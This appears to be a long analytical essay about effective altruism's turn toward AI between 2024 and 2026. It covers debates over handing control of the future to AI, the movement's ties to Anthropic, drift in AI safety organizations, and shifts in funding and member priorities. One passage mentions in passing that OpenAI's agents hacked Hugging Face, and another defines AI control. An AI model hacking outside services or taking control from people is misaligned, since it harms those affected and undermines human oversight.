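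MacAskill has moved some way from simply adding up welfare. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), he discusses his "saturation view", on which variety has value in itself and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less. He also wants AI systems to have broad prosocial drives without promoting a particular moral theory. These positions address the cruder version of the complaint. Neither settles what counts as one AI, and the saturation view may make that question more pressing because it requires someone to decide when two lives are of the same kind. The view's main drawback is that it limits how much additional suffering of a familiar kind can matter.

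In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) made the far harsher charge that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. On the saturation view, filling the universe with copies of the happiest mind would be a poor use of it. But a varied population of AIs could still rate well under that view without any humans, so the view alone would not reassure him.

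### The ties to AI companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies, and too open to handing the future to AI, to restrain the industry. He thought humanists should take the lead instead. The article appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. At the time, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruists for trying to restrain the industry.

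Several sources document EA's closeness to Anthropic. The AFP article carried by eNCA describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a key figure in EA's early days, though he now denies any link. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that the listing had created billionaires and multimillionaires at the company who are effective altruists or at least curious about the movement. When Nick Laing listed EA's recent successes in reply to MacAskill, he included Anthropic's place at the frontier of AI, "with ongoing EA influence". Geoffrey Miller, who accused 80,000 Hours of sending young people to AI companies, would have counted this as a failure.

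These ties create a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of AI companies, and so reduce the donations that EA organizations hope to receive from those companies' employees. Friendships, status and access to inside information can also make people reluctant to oppose a company. Another commenter on MacAskill's post complained that some people who rose through EA now want to speed AI up, naming Leopold Aschenbrenner and the start-up Mechanize. The commenter also complained that ordinary members could not cast even a token vote against them.

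Some of the problems MacAskill wants people to work on are hard to influence from outside the AI companies. He told Wiblin that a handful of these companies decide how AI systems will use their discretion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave this as one reason for moving from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. He wanted to help design Claude's character and the document that sets it out, though he was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him. Forethought's proposed organization for testing AI character would be more independent of the companies, but it could only judge what they had already built.

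Williams's second charge concerns "handoverism", which his follow-up, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), defined as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He called it mainstream in EA and extremely unpopular with the public, and cited an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. That community only partly overlaps with EA, so the estimate is indirect evidence about effective altruists. Amodei had just denied that he or Anthropic supported handover, but Williams thought Amodei's essays and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders made it reasonable to infer that they did.

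Some of the disagreement comes from treating a hypothetical as a plan. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objected to an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if a superintelligence were godlike in both intelligence and benevolence, people should just ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Someone can agree with Alexander and still distrust any AI a company is likely to build. But Zhou also cited a 2023 slide in which Anthropic envisioned "utopia ruled by God in a box", which is harder to dismiss as a thought experiment.

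MacAskill's views are a good answer to the charge that effective altruists want to hand over the future. He supports slowing the intelligence explosion. He told Wiblin that he is "very pro distribution of power", because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He also opposes locking in today's best guess about what is good. He does expect people to leave more and more decisions to AI, but this is a forecast, not a recommendation, and it is one of his reasons for working on AI character now.

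Other effective altruists have gone further than MacAskill. Some donate to campaigns for a pause, and in one poll of EA Forum users only 5% wanted to accelerate AI. People with ties to a company do not always stay quiet. In his October 2025 post, MacAskill mentioned a researcher who gave up a large fraction of his family's wealth to be free to speak about AI.

None of this shows that EA could lead an effort to stop superintelligence. MacAskill's preferred pause would begin only after companies had built human-level AI, whereas Williams wants to stop the industry. Forethought has also studied how a group of democracies might build superintelligence together, mainly as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any such middle way is stable. He wrote that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he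 knows of that avoids handover and is not at least as doomed. He argued that AI companies know people don't want handover but have nothing better to offer.

If Mowshowitz is right, supporting a slowdown is not enough, because people will face the same choice when it ends. MacAskill would need to explain how people could keep the final say once AI makes most decisions, or support stopping until that question is answered. Williams's humanists would be better placed to ask for a stop, since they would have less to lose if AI companies shrank. They would still need people who understand chips and training well enough to check for cheating, and many of those people came into the field through effective altruism.

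## Whether AI work keeps its purpose without effective altruism

Many people who came to AI through effective altruism now say only that they work on AI safety. In his 2025 essay *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Matt Reardon called this a tidal wave among prominent people and organizations. He warned that AI safety, which these people had chosen because it looked like the best way to do good, was becoming an end in itself. If they stopped asking what was good, he argued, they might keep building institutions and gaining influence that no longer served that purpose.

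He accepted part of the case for the change, agreeing that labels carry unwanted associations, that alliances need people who don't share a philosophy, and that nobody who works on AI has to start by stating their moral views. In an earlier essay he had objected to people who went further and disowned the movement. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, for example, has said that she is not an expert on effective altruism, although her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy.

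### What Reardon saw

Reardon's main example is a retreat held by a local group that had dropped the EA name. He guessed that three or four of the 25 or so attendees were vegetarian or vegan. Based on the retreats he knew before 2023, he would have expected 17 or 18, about 70%. When someone gave a short talk on earning to give, most of the audience nodded along, a few took offense, and a few asked basic questions, such as whether governments should do this instead. Nearly all the other sessions were about technical AI safety or AI policy.

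This evidence is weak. Reardon labels the account fictionalized, so readers can't tell which details are real, and his figure for earlier retreats is from memory. Diet is also an odd measure of whether people who work on AI want to do good. One reader who agreed with much of the essay called veganism one of the least cost-effective ways to help. The response to the talk is stronger evidence, because people used to comparing charities would not need to ask whether any of them work. But a group may drop the EA name to attract people who have never thought about such questions.

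He also cited the 80,000 Hours decision, which he took to mean that the organization considered the analysis finished, and the BlueDot graduates who seemed unaware of existential risk. He said he had singled out BlueDot because its courses were public, and that he had seen worse from groups he did not name.

Some people defended the change as more honest, since organizers had always judged their programs mainly by how many people moved into AI. Reardon replied that this assumed what was in dispute. He argued that if organizers wanted people to do the most good, they should also have been pleased when someone with a talent for animal welfare work chose it, or when someone found a mistake in the argument for AI. He added that "AI safety" covers everything from preventing extinction to preventing petty scams, so an organization that keeps its aim vague to attract talented staff may hire people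 who don't share it.

### How influence can replace its purpose

Reardon thought that many AI organizations founded by effective altruists were doing ordinary, lower-stakes work to build credibility, which they planned to use against existential risk once clearer policy options appeared. He compared them to idealistic politicians who compromise for years to gain power and then never use it for what they believed in.

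A reader distinguished three ways the plan could fail.

- **Never spending the influence.** The organization keeps its aim, but it could always gain more influence first, and nobody can be sure that AGI is close. If AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year, an organization that waits five years before acting has a 56% chance of being too late.
- **Changing values step by step.** The blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might accept, but the next pill would then be slightly easier to take. Similarly, someone who spends years among officials may come to care more about beating China than about preventing extinction. An organization can also change through hiring. Newcomers shift its culture a little, the staff most concerned about existential risk leave, and the culture shifts further.
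- **Pursuing status after it stops tracking good work.** Effective altruists respected people who were frugal, principled and serious about existential risk, so wanting their respect led people toward useful work. In the wider world of AI, people gain respect by building better products or taking up popular issues.

The reader guessed, without real evidence, that the third was the most common, and did not think organizations should respond by staying small. Reardon thought all three were happening and reinforced each other.

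These problems have different remedies. An organization could set a date by which it will use its influence, and it could commit in advance to limits on how far it will compromise, as Alexander advised Gandhi to do. Only the third problem gives people a clear reason to stay close to other effective altruists, and even their respect was an unreliable guide, since they greatly respected Sam Bankman-Fried.

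Another commenter put more of the blame on funding, saying that EA had few large funders and that they cared more about specific AI safety work than about broad moral inquiry. Reardon replied that Open Philanthropy would be enthusiastic about funding perhaps 200 people in the world to lead AI safety work, so those people could safely be 20 or 30% more open about their motives. The commenter answered that leaders worry about having to fire staff, and that people tend to come to believe what suits their funding.

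Reardon largely agreed, but he did not think Open Philanthropy wanted its grantees to care less about existential risk. He thought funders and grantees had both become embarrassed to talk plainly about values. If so, either could begin to fix the problem by talking more plainly.

### Koehler's reply

Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, shared several of Reardon's worries but thought he had misunderstood the decision. She argued that every organization has to aim at something more specific than "the good". 80,000 Hours used to aim at career changes across many areas, and it now aims to help people make AGI go well. She saw both aims as stand-ins for the organization's purpose, which was still to do good.

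She cited the website team's internal strategy as evidence. The team wanted readers to understand what AI might do, learn EA's way of thinking, and move into a better career position. Pursuing all three aims made the site more complicated and would put some people off, but she thought that without EA's way of thinking, people might take any job with "AI safety" in its name. She also wrote that the analysis was not finished, since Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had spent several weeks comparing problems such as AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and misalignment.

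Koehler is right that some stand-in is unavoidable, and her examples are good evidence that staff were still thinking about priorities, though they all concern priorities within AI. 80,000 Hours used to count a reader who considered the arguments and chose animal welfare as a success, and many such readers might have made staff reconsider their ranking. Those readers no longer count as successes under the new aim, so the organization is less likely to learn from its users that it has chosen the wrong problem.

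In a memo for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, Koehler argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community because this would help AGI go well. This was her own view, though it shaped her team's strategy. She compared the work of making AGI go well to a start-up still testing products, rather than a factory that only needs more workers and money, because people in the field have to keep changing their plans. For example, researchers had only recently begun to worry about AI-enabled power grabs and were still working out what to do about them.

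She also thought they needed to reason explicitly about morality. Common sense offers little guidance on what rights AI systems should have, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI. AI also brings money, hype and political power, and a moral community can reward people for resisting them. She agreed that in familiar situations, where experience has shaped their intuitions, people can do good without talking about morality, but she did not expect the world to stay familiar as AI developed.

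Koehler then compared EA with three alternatives, including the School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement launched by the writer Rutger Bregman.

| Community | Prepares people for new problems | Explicitly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Focused on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less so; mainly about reasoning well | Yes | Yes |
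| AI safety field outside EA and rationalism | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes, mainly misalignment and misuse |
| School for Moral Ambition | Possibly | Yes | Not yet | No |

She admitted she did not know the other communities well, and after years in EA she is not a neutral judge of it. She thought a new movement designed for AGI might be better in theory but would take a long time to build and would probably fail.

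One person who read Koehler's memo before she published it doubted that teaching the concepts achieved much in itself. They thought EA's materials mainly attract people who already think this way and bring them together. Koehler thought the materials also changed how people think. If the skeptic is right, most of the value comes from the people one meets, so an AI organization could not get the same benefit by adding a few EA readings to its training.

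### The case for leaving EA behind

At Constellation, an office for people who work on AI safety, MacAskill often heard people say that EA had already done its job. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he feared that people would come to see EA as a "bootloader" for AI safety, like the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed.

One claim behind this view is that people no longer need to ask what to work on. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied to Koehler's memo that this would mean people had already found every important consideration and line of work for the years before AI makes them obsolete. That seems very unlikely, given how recently people noticed some of the problems.

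The other claim, that the EA label makes alliances harder, is more convincing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates long worked privately with researchers, executives and policymakers, and may have to give up some control of their message to win public support. Zabel had a similar concern about recruits in 2022. The Trump administration's attacks in 2026 made the label more damaging. But dropping it offers limited protection, because it doesn't change a group's funding or history. Reardon had warned that well-informed people would make the connection to EA anyway.

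The new language can also narrow the work. Barnes (November 2023) observed in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that EA organizations were talking less about longtermism and more about "global catastrophic risks". He thought this might bring in resources but harm other longtermist work and the community's reasoning. Some of the problems MacAskill later proposed, such as space governance and the rights of AI systems, are hard to classify as catastrophic risks.

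Some people have dropped the label because they disagree with EA. One AI safety researcher, who is vegan and has received EA funding, told Reardon that they rejected utilitarianism, longtermism, radical impartiality and moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. They saw improving the world as cooperation for mutual benefit, and said their decision had nothing to do with FTX or public relations.

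A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* gave two more reasons why people call themselves only "EA-adjacent": they feel betrayed by leaders, and they are confused about what the name stands for. Others have kept the label, including the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who announced in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist. Reardon had praised Nanda, among others, for staying in touch with the moral purpose of their work. People keep or drop the name for many reasons, so the number who drop it is a poor measure of how many have lost that purpose.

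### Whether effective altruists do better AI safety work

If people with an EA outlook do unusually valuable work on AI, the field has a practical reason to stay close to the movement. MacAskill supported that premise with a list of 13 researchers from Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker. The list includes Rohin Shah, Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Parikh considered them at least close to EA because they share its scope sensitivity, altruism and willingness to take strange ideas seriously.

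He acknowledged several weaknesses. He knows many effective altruists, so their names come to mind more easily. Some people on the list would reject the label. EA may have attracted such people in its early years and since lost the ability to. He also thought some effective altruists were making AI much more dangerous.

The field's early dependence on EA creates a further selection effect. Suppose 1,000 people entered the field through EA and 100 by other routes, and each had a 1% chance of becoming prominent. On average, ten people from EA and one from elsewhere would become prominent, even though an EA background made no difference to anyone's chances.

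One commenter noticed that the result also depends on what counts as valuable work. If the best work is what small institutes do to prevent catastrophe, and EA steers people into those institutes, most of the best people will come from EA. Few effective altruists study cultural bias in AI or AI's effects on jobs, but Parikh probably wouldn't rank that research as highly. Another commenter objected that the people who build AGI have the most influence over it and are not especially close to EA. Parikh replied that he had meant people whose influence is good. This clarifies his claim but makes it depend even more on his own view of what is good.

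A fairer test would compare people who entered the same training program in the same year, and have judges rate their later work without knowing who came from EA. Neither MacAskill nor Parikh offered such a comparison. The closest thing in the discussion was one commenter's estimate that effective altruists made up less than 25% of the teams that handle misuse at leading AI companies, but over 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects the commenter had worked on.

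The commenter was replying to Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and had called EA's AI safety work a "talent program for Anthropic". The estimate suggests that effective altruists are more willing than others to take unattractive jobs, but it rests on one person's experience. Elmore answered that the companies still attract many of the most talented people.

MacAskill also thought an EA outlook might help because the most valuable work often comes from understanding the whole situation and noticing something important that almost nobody is doing. His examples were information security and AI control (getting useful work from AI systems safely even if they are misaligned). Shlegeris had told him that safety researchers collaborate better when they share an intellectual background. This is a good reason to value EA while much of the field comes from it, but any other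 shared background might work as well, and the advantage will shrink as more people enter the field in other ways.

Another commenter saw past involvement in EA as a sign of good motives. AI work can now bring wealth and power, so people's motives for doing it are harder to judge. Someone who first worked on other causes, and switched when the arguments changed, has given some evidence that they want to do good. This evidence becomes more useful as salaries rise, but few students who enter the field through an AI safety course will have had the chance to provide it.

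### Members who drift away

In *My EA Senescence*, posted nine days after MacAskill urged experienced members to speak up, an early member gave a much simpler reason for withdrawing, which was that EA had become boring. The author still agreed with most of EA's positions, still donated, and had no complaint about FTX. The author compared EA's early years to the old Royal Society, where one person might demonstrate how gases behave and the next might show what lungs look like under a microscope. In the author's view, EA had since become more like modern science. The author was glad that someone would write 10,000 words on whether shrimp can suffer, but did not want to read them.

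Specialization could explain some of what Reardon saw. As AI safety grows, its researchers have more to read in their own field and less time for malaria or population ethics, whatever they think of EA. The author's continued donations also show that someone can leave the community and keep its aims. But a donor can rely on other people's research to choose a charity, while someone choosing between AI jobs, with money and prestige at stake, may need more help from people who will question the choice.

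Effective altruists might not question it enough. Another forum post that October argued that AI safety within EA had its own narrow view of the world. The author, who admitted to writing from impressions, thought the field attracted people who already expected AGI soon, and that these people then became senior, set the research agenda and funded others who agreed. In the author's view, they also saw rising test scores as evidence of danger without asking how well the scores predicted harm. The author also wrote that AI systems behaved nothing like strong optimizers, which is harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the argument about who enters and rises in the field does not depend on this claim.

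One commenter thought the criticism might be true of AI safety within EA but not of the wider field. The commenter had in mind attendees of an international AI safety conference, who treated catastrophe as a serious possibility rather than a near certainty and also worried about war, inequality and climate change. This is only one person's impression, but it conflicts with Koehler's doubts about the AI safety field outside EA.

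### Who would notice a mistake

Reardon returned to the subject in March 2026, describing the professional AI safety field as a worthwhile experiment that had become "the only lifeboat in a storm" after FTX collapsed. He thought people had followed a series of reasonable steps: they worked on the most important problem to do the most good, recruited more people to get more of that work done, and left out the philosophy to attract those recruits. He wrote that the best effective altruists believe in the tools more than the conclusions.

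A commenter who works outside AI doubted that a movement could be stable if its members believed in its tools more than its conclusions but also treated AI safety as settled. The commenter thought people in other fields were the best placed to notice if the movement was wrong about AI, but were getting less and less out of taking part, and gave Forethought as an example. Its predecessor, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, had supported dozens of doctoral students from a range of fields and paid for them to spend a month together in Oxford. The new organization focused on the AI transition and seemed to rely mainly on its own staff.

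The commenter agreed that AI was the most important issue of the time, but would not abandon a career built over many years. Someone who can attend two conferences a year may learn more at a global health conference than at one full of AI researchers. Reardon accepted that specialists gain little professionally from EA. He thought it was still useful for people who had not yet chosen a field, and for anyone who wanted to maintain their motivation and their understanding of the world's needs.

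Losing these members could do more damage than losing a name. AI safety researchers could discuss first principles every week and still miss a mistake if they had all built their careers on the same answer.

The training network that Reardon co-founded tries to keep the question open among students. It plans to give organizers a library of about 200 articles and their groups up to $20,000 for expenses. It also wants organizers to give a full hearing to people with other ideas about doing good. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* instead prioritizes increasing the number of people in the later stages of involvement, where CEA thinks it can best see real impact.

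Reardon said he was "maximizing EA ideas" rather than impact, and would judge groups by how well their members argued with him. He would still consider the project a failure if very few of those members went on to do ambitious, useful work. His approach gives organizers less reason to push students toward AI, but it carries the same danger he saw in AI safety, because spreading EA's ideas is also only a means of doing good, and a group can enjoy discussing them for years without helping anyone.

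## Where the money and members' priorities went

In the AFP article that eNCA carried in November 2026, Zach Robinson said that global health had for many years received "much more money than AI". That was clearly true of effective altruist spending in 2024, but the gap had narrowed a great deal by 2025, and AI may have received more in 2026.

### What the main funders spent

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave more than $650 million in 2022 and more than $750 million in 2023. It gave over $650 million in 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving*. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that it gave over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. Smith (2026) wrote in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

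The split by cause has to be pieced together from several sources. Coefficient has published figures for parts of its AI work, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, estimates the total from Coefficient's public grants. For global health, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives the amount that went to charities GiveWell recommends. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* covers all the money GiveWell directs, in years that run from February to January.

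| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, all causes | over $650 million | over $1 billion | on track for $2 billion |
| Coefficient, technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | n/a |
| Coefficient, all AI safety (outside estimate) | n/a | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Coefficient, through GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | $128 million | $1 billion committed |
| GiveWell, all money directed | $397 million | $427 million | may reach $1 billion |

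Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. GiveWell directed more than twice as much that year. The $168 million may leave out AI policy grants, but those grants would have had to exceed $168 million for Coefficient's AI total to match GiveWell's.

The totals for 2025 are much closer. The *Bulletin* puts Coefficient's AI grants at $400 million and those of other funders at about $150 million. This count includes some general work on catastrophic risks and some funders with no particular tie to EA, but it leaves out Coefficient's private grants. For global health, GiveWell's total was $427 million, and Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that Coefficient approved more than $400 million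 for global health and wellbeing. About $128 million probably appears in both totals, so together they come to roughly $700 million. Some of that went to campaigns for chickens and to housing reform in California, so global health may still have received more than AI, but hardly "much more". Within Coefficient alone, AI probably received at least as much as global health.

The *Bulletin* expects the funders it lists to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. Its estimate for Coefficient, which makes up more than half of that, looks high. If Coefficient gives $2 billion in total, including $1 billion through GiveWell, then $1 billion for AI would leave nothing for farm animals or for the biosecurity team, which expects to direct over $100 million (see Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity*). Berger had also warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically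 in 2026, because he would rather help start organizations that could use far more money in 2027 and 2028.

### Why AI forecasts helped to fund bednets

In July, Coefficient raised its planned 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a "one-off surge" and attributes it mainly to Coefficient's expectation that other donors, and Good Ventures itself, will soon have much more to give. If they do, the cheapest ways to save lives will be harder to find later, and charities need time to grow before the money arrives.

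To spend so much, Coefficient had to accept less good per dollar. It halved its standard for global health grants, which now have to save a year of healthy life, or do something equally valuable, for about $100. GiveWell had already lowered its standard that year.

AI was a secondary reason for the surge in Coefficient's global health giving. Coefficient thinks that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need far less global health charity, so money set aside for that cause does more good if donors spend it soon. A belief in short AI timelines contributed to this increase, but it led 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient's predecessor had funded, to stop writing about careers in global health.

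EA Funds, now part of CEA, moved the other way on a much smaller scale. Its Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, is closing. A Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million in seed money is replacing it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. The fund will consider some of the problems MacAskill proposed, including digital sentience, but apart from post-AGI governance, EA Funds expects them to make up a small minority of grants.

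### Why staff and attention differ from spending

A movement can have most of its staff working on AI while spending most of its money on global health. Suppose a movement has a $100 million budget and 100 workers, each paid $200,000. If 80 of them work on AI and the other 20 run a bednet program that spends the rest of the budget, AI has 80% of the staff and 16% of the money.

A few people can decide to spend a large amount of money on bednets. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a single $212 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, more than it spent on technical AI safety in all of 2025. Its AI giving in 2025 was spread across at least 226 grants, and the *Bulletin* estimates that about 70 of its staff work on AI. GiveWell also researches the health grants it recommends, so Coefficient can increase them without hiring many people.

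AI funding is harder to spend. Coefficient staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that each grantmaker they don't hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. In his letter, Berger attributed part of the shortage to AI companies, where some of the people he wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year. Low spending can therefore reflect a lack of staff even when the funder wants to spend more.

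AI led the main-stage content at CEA's conferences partly because people in the field want others to change careers and are still debating basic questions. The case for bednets is fairly settled, and bednet programs mainly need donors. So even where Robinson's figures about money are right, a newcomer can't use them to predict what they will hear about at an EA event.

### The team that pays for community building

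Much of the money for EA's own organizations comes from Coefficient's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, which funds groups that find, train and connect people who want to reduce these risks. Berger described the team's work in 2024 as including courses, career coaching, research mentorship, media production, fundraising and help for people changing careers. BlueDot Impact is one of its grantees.

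CEA depends mainly on this team for funding, so Zach Robinson was reluctant to use the team's money for a conference purely about animals. The team's remit also affects which results matter. If a student comes to an EA conference and decides to work on malaria, CEA can count that as a success by its own principles, but the student's decision does little for a funder that wants to prevent catastrophes.

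Coefficient funds EA work on other causes through its Effective Giving and Careers Fund, which is for work on global health and wellbeing. Its grantees include Giving What We Can and Animal Advocacy Careers. An organization for people who haven't yet chosen a cause doesn't fit neatly into either budget, although CEA has had enough money to run general courses and conferences.

In 2023, EA Funds tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. According to *EA Funds organisational update Open Philanthropy matching*, it replaced a fixed grant with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 others donated to two of its funds. It wanted its staff to feel "less beholden" and more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. This gave small donors more influence, though most of the money still came from Open Philanthropy.

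### A new name and more donors

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its capacity-building work moved into two new funds, one for transformative AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. The team and its work stayed the same. Coefficient Giving said in an EA Forum post that its relationship with EA had not changed and that it would still fund organizations like CEA.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for renaming itself Coefficient Giving had little to do with EA. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that people equated Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, although it now worked with many donors. Journalists had confused it with OpenAI, and potential grantees had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. The old name also referred to an unusual degree of openness, which the organization had found hard to maintain as it grew.

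More importantly, every program became a fund that outside donors could support directly. Coefficient accepted that its split between causes might now differ from the one it would consider best. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025. Donors who give only to the AI fund choose the cause themselves, so as outside donors' share grows, Coefficient's spending will reflect its staff's priorities less closely.

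Berger was more guarded about the movement by September 2026. He told Smith that the EA label "has a lot of baggage at this point" and that many of his staff came from outside EA. He still agreed with EA's goal, and Coefficient still paid for much of the movement's infrastructure.

### What members wanted

The best evidence on members' priorities comes from the EA Survey. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Julie Pedersen and David Moss report answers from about 1,850 people. Respondents rated how much of EA's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to "top priority".

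| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | about 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Global health led easily in the first survey of members' priorities, in 2015. In 2019 it still had the most top-priority answers, followed by climate change and then AI, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. AI later tied with global health. Most causes gained support until 2020 and then lost it, but AI and animal welfare rose throughout and were the only two to rise between 2022 and 2024.

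Members had thus moved toward AI before 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, but they still supported other causes. When asked to divide EA's resources, they gave an average of about 37% to people alive today or soon, 35% to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. Animals almost certainly got less from Coefficient, the movement's largest funder, than members wanted. A quarter of its 2025 giving would have been about $250 million, well over half of what it approved that year for people and farm animals together.

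The main divide was between more and less engaged members:

| Share of resources for | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Highly engaged respondents also rated AI, animal welfare and building the EA movement higher. Engagement predicted priorities better than any other trait Pedersen and Moss examined, including age, gender and being a student. People may come to favor AI as they learn the arguments, as Robinson did. People who care most about poverty may also drift away from events that are mostly about AI. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

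Pedersen and Moss also found that effective altruists who rated AI highly as a cause were more likely to think the long-term future matters most, although Claire Zabel had argued in 2022 that nobody needs that premise to worry about AI. Support for AI rose after 2022 while agreement with longtermism fell very slightly, so longtermism is unlikely to explain the rise.

All these results come from people who chose to answer. Those who left EA over its turn to AI would mostly be missing, as would people who donate but never read the forum or a newsletter. Fewer people rated causes than in 2022, when about 3,000 did, which makes the trend harder to interpret. If highly engaged people went from half of respondents to 70%, the average share for longtermist causes would rise from 34.3% to 36.1% without anyone changing their mind. The 2019 survey report had also noted that only a study following the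 same people over time could show whether members change their views or the membership changes.

### Money from AI companies

The largest change to EA's finances may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, or around 18 times what Coefficient expected to give in 2026. Her highest estimate of annual spending is $100 billion. Anthropic's listing has since gone ahead.

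These are estimates of what people intend to give, and much of the money may go to causes unrelated to EA. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would receive, because Anthropic's donors are many separate individuals. He also rejected the description of Coefficient as an "Anthropic Foundation", although Smith called it a favorite of Anthropic's executives.

Some of the new money had already arrived or been budgeted. The *Bulletin* reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and estimates that about $250 million of that would go to AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and, judging by figures on its website, about $177 million in the first half of 2026.

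Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go toward making the AI transition go well. EA Funds thinks there would then be too few organizations able to use the money, and designed its new fund to help people start them. But Coefficient expects the same wealth to also reach global health, and based its $1 billion for GiveWell partly on that expectation.

This ties funding for bednets to the price of AI shares. Coefficient acknowledged that its forecast depended on "extremely volatile assets" and that the money might never come. If AI companies lost most of their value, health charities that had expanded in 2026 could lose expected donors at the same time as AI safety groups, even though malaria would be just as deadly.

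It also adds to the conflicts of interest that critics of EA's ties to AI companies describe. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it received from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient itself would not profit if those companies grew, but the policy does not cover the shares its donors own.
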